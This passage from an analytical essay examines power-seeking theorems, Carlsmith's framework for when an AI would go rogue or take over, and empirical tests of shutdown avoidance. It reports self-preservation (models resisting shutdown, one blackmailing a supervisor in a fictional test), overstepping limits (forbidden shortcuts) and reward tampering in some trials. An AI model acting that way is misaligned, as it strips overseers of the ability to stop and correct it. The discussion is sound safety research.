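That would be worrying if slightly different training could easily have given the agent in the first row one of the other arrangements. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to read the concern, but finds it implausible for an intelligent agent that can learn values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values the other way round. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, helping is best in only a quarter of the possible arrangements, yet he is hardly more likely to harm her.

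Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They describe the members of an orbit as voting on which option is better, and add in a footnote that people may in practice be more likely to specify some members than others. So counting each member once doesn't forecast which goals agents will have. They also write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power, but that we do have some information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They argue that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

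The count gives one way to measure how hard it would be to train an agent to prefer shutdown. For the agent in Thorstad's example to prefer shutdown 90% of the time, training would have to make each of the 321 favourable arrangements about 38 times as likely as each of the others. If shutdown were one of a million possible endings, the factor would be about nine million.

But training can overcome these odds for many states at once. If an agent learns to value doing what it is told, every state it could reach by disobeying becomes less attractive, however many the model contains. The count is a good measure of the difficulty only if what the agent learns about one state doesn't apply to the others. I think Thorstad was right to reject that assumption when he criticized Krakovna and Kramar's treatment of training-compatible goals.

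He accepts that training sometimes produces the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, later collected keys and ignored the chests. But he says the argument needs much worse errors than these. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it outweighed disempowering everyone.

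Thorstad doubts that capable systems will make errors of that size. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in an example of Russell's. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but fairly weak evidence about how an agent would behave during a long task.

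### Turner's verdict

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his 2019 blog post about the theorems. He said the post's narrow technical claims were correct but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that he expected it to mislead researchers who had not absorbed the argument of an essay he published in 2022.

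That essay is about training methods in which reward directly adjusts an agent's policy. Turner argues that reward in such training strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than stating what the agent should want. If trainers press a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognize and handle rubbish, because it was doing those things when the reward came. The robot may later discover that the button produces reward, but this gives it no reason to press the button, because its training has not made it care about the button.

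Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Some theorems show that learning eventually reaches an optimal policy, but he considers them irrelevant here because they require far more thorough exploration than a real agent could manage. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

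If the reward function that designers write and the goal an agent ends up with are different things, we can't infer what agents will pursue by counting the reward functions designers might choose. Turner's later work with Tadepalli avoids this inference by treating the reward function as a setting that influences training.

"Practically irrelevant" still seems too strong to me. The mathematics is the same if R stands for whatever a trained agent values, provided that the agent pursues it competently. Turner reasons in a similar way in his essay. He argues that a robot that cares about rubbish would avoid pressing its own reward button, because that would change its values and leave rubbish lying around, and that agents with most other goals would avoid it too, because of instrumental convergence. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds in a footnote that the AI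 would probably want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. The essay therefore undermines one way of counting goals, but leaves open whether agents with stable goals would have reasons to seek control.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his supporting arguments. He had assumed that an agent would have no concept of reward early in training, so training could not strengthen a desire for it. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks training is more likely to produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake than he thought in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a model gradually towards altering its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

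### When incentives to seek power win

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives reasons to expect goal-directed agents, and these reasons hold whether or not reward becomes the goal. He argues that to seek power for the usual instrumental reasons, an AI has to choose between plans, act on the plan it chooses, stick to it for long enough and consider plans that involve seeking power. It also has to care about some outcome over a long enough period for the power to be useful. For example, extra computing resources may not help a coding agent that has to finish in ten minutes.

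Carlsmith thinks developers are already aiming for most of this, because they want systems that can carry out a scientific experiment, complete a week-long coding project or run a company. He is less sure that they are aiming for long-term goals, since many useful tasks are short. But such goals could arise by accident, for instance if an agent trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

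Such an agent has some reason to seek power, but it may have better reasons not to. Carlsmith says that discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own earlier work, have been too vague about this. He compares an AI's best plan for seeking power in unintended ways, its "rogue" option, with the best alternative. Four attitudes matter:

- *Ambition* is how much the AI values the power it would get.
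- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- *Satisfaction* is how good the best alternative is by its own standards.

Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, but if p is the chance of success, we can write a rough condition for going rogue:

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

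His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of success and would have to live abroad under a false identity afterward. Suppose her ambition is 10, her inhibition 4, her failure aversion 8 and her satisfaction 1. The left-hand side is then −1, so she keeps her job. She would steal the money only if her chance of success were above 64%.

The calculation is much simpler for an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Failure is so unlikely that the AI can ignore it, and it can probably find a route that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. Its choice then depends only on whether its ambition exceeds its satisfaction. Carlsmith points out that choosing takeover requires only a very weak form of instrumental convergence in this case, because the AI needs to see only some instrumental value in having taken over,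 compared with the best alternative. I would add that an aversion to ruling people, however it came to rule them, would still restrain the AI by lowering its ambition.

He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if AI progress were extremely fast. But he doesn't think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and could help keep the agent in check. People would then depend on those systems too, and could lose control if several of them sought power at once.

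Carlsmith's framework also shows that the theorems are most informative when an agent can easily avoid shutdown and has no particular inhibitions about doing so. Corollary 6.14 assumes that the agent can reach some ending other than shutdown with certainty, which leaves out the risk of failure. A reward function can include inhibitions, but the theorems count it as just one member of its orbit. When an agent would have to take risks or act against its training, we need to know its actual goals. Tarsney similarly concluded that instrumental convergence may have little predictive value when seeking power is risky.

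### Tests of shutdown avoidance

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language-model agents avoid shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad discusses what he considers the most comprehensive assessment, an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

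Explicit instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. With a prompt to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only with an instruction that shutdown had priority over everything else.

Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. He denies that this tells us much about resistance when a catastrophe is at stake, and gives four reasons:

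- The task involved no significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that persisted after clear instructions came from one model, Grok 4.
- A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions clearer still.

The DeepMind result is the strongest evidence against self-preservation as the explanation. Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent that wanted to survive would have had more reason to resist then. The models had probably resisted because they were trying to finish the maths problems, as instructed.

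Thorstad also mentions a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The experiment was part of a study of 16 models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the study and notes that the scenario made a harmful action the only way to protect the model's goal. It concludes that existing evidence isn't yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns of behaviour that the scenario triggers.

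### Tests in more ordinary settings

Later tests address some of these criticisms by using more ordinary work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and engineering tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking budget credits from another team without approval or keeping a machine running past its planned shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

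The experiment is most informative about why agents took shortcuts, because it varied the conditions separately. There were 210 runs in each condition.

| Is the shortcut allowed? | Does it help with the task? | Can the official procedure succeed? | Runs in which the agent took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | 1.9% |
| the rules are vague | yes | yes | 6.7% |
| yes | yes | yes | 8.1% |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5% |
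| no | yes | no | 17.6% |

When the shortcut was allowed, making it useless reduced its use from 8.1% to 0.5%, so usefulness clearly affects whether agents take it. Telling the agent that the task was critically important didn't change the overall rate. Even when the official procedure couldn't succeed, agents mostly left the task unfinished rather than break the rules. The tasks were short simulations with no real consequences, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. They add that an earlier study of scheming by Hopman and colleagues also found low rates in realistic settings, though these were very sensitive to prompts that encouraged agents to act independently.

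In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested compliance on a larger scale. They inserted a shutdown request into records of agents in the middle of programming and command-line tasks, then recorded the response. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorized operator. They ran 63,000 tests in total across seven models.

| Source of the records | Tests in which the agent did not comply | Share of those in which it put the task first |
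|---|---|---|
| benchmark of software bugs | 0.8% | 12% |
| benchmark of command-line tasks | 3.6% | 22% |
| real conversations with developers | 1.4% | 26% |

Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Agents also commonly said that the request looked suspicious or that the work was nearly finished, and many gave no reason. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so an agent can evidently know that an order is legitimate and still carry on.

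Some refusals may be sensible caution. Fable 5 failed to comply in 23% of command-line tests in earlier runs without signatures, but in none when it could check a signature. An agent that obeys every request to stop is easy to stop with a fake one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones.

Biyani and colleagues tested only goals agents received in their instructions, so the results may not apply to harmful goals an agent acquired during training. They also measured only what happens after a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would have received a perfect score.

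### Do the tests bear on the theorems?

Experiments can show whether a theorem's assumptions fit real agents, but they can't refute the theorem itself. Turner and colleagues' theorems hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. The tests mostly give agents a fixed task and vary the conditions, so they can't measure what share of possible goals favours staying on.

The shutdown tests do provide some evidence about the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit. In Biyani and colleagues' experiment, continuing to run would usually have helped an agent finish its task, so an agent that cared only about finishing would have ignored most orders to stop. Agents failed to comply in only about 2% of tests overall. Something else usually outweighed the task, presumably their training to follow instructions. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which allow any particular goal to favour shutdown,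 but it is a good reason not to use the theorems' proportions to predict how agents trained in this way will behave.

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most relevant result because the theorems assume that agents choose actions for what they achieve, and the comparison gives that assumption some support. But as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out, showing that an action is useful for one task doesn't establish convergence across different final goals. A more direct test would give copies of an agent many different goals in the same environment and count how many keep their options open.

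Low rates are also only somewhat reassuring about the situation that worries Carlsmith most, because these agents had little to gain from disobeying and none had an easy route to great power.

### Questions to ask about a new theorem

1. Does it support Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit or Catastrophic Goal Pursuit?
2. Does the reward function represent the training signal or what the trained agent values? If it represents the training signal, what connects it to the agent's behaviour?
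3. Which goals does the theorem count, and why should we expect training to produce goals like those?
4. Does the result depend on treating every state's reward as separate, so that learning to obey in one situation has no effect on others?
5. Can the agent fail, and does the model represent what it would lose by failing or by breaking a rule?
6. Is there anyone else in the model, and does the theorem show that they lose something?
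7. What behaviour in a real system would show that the theorem's assumptions don't apply to it?
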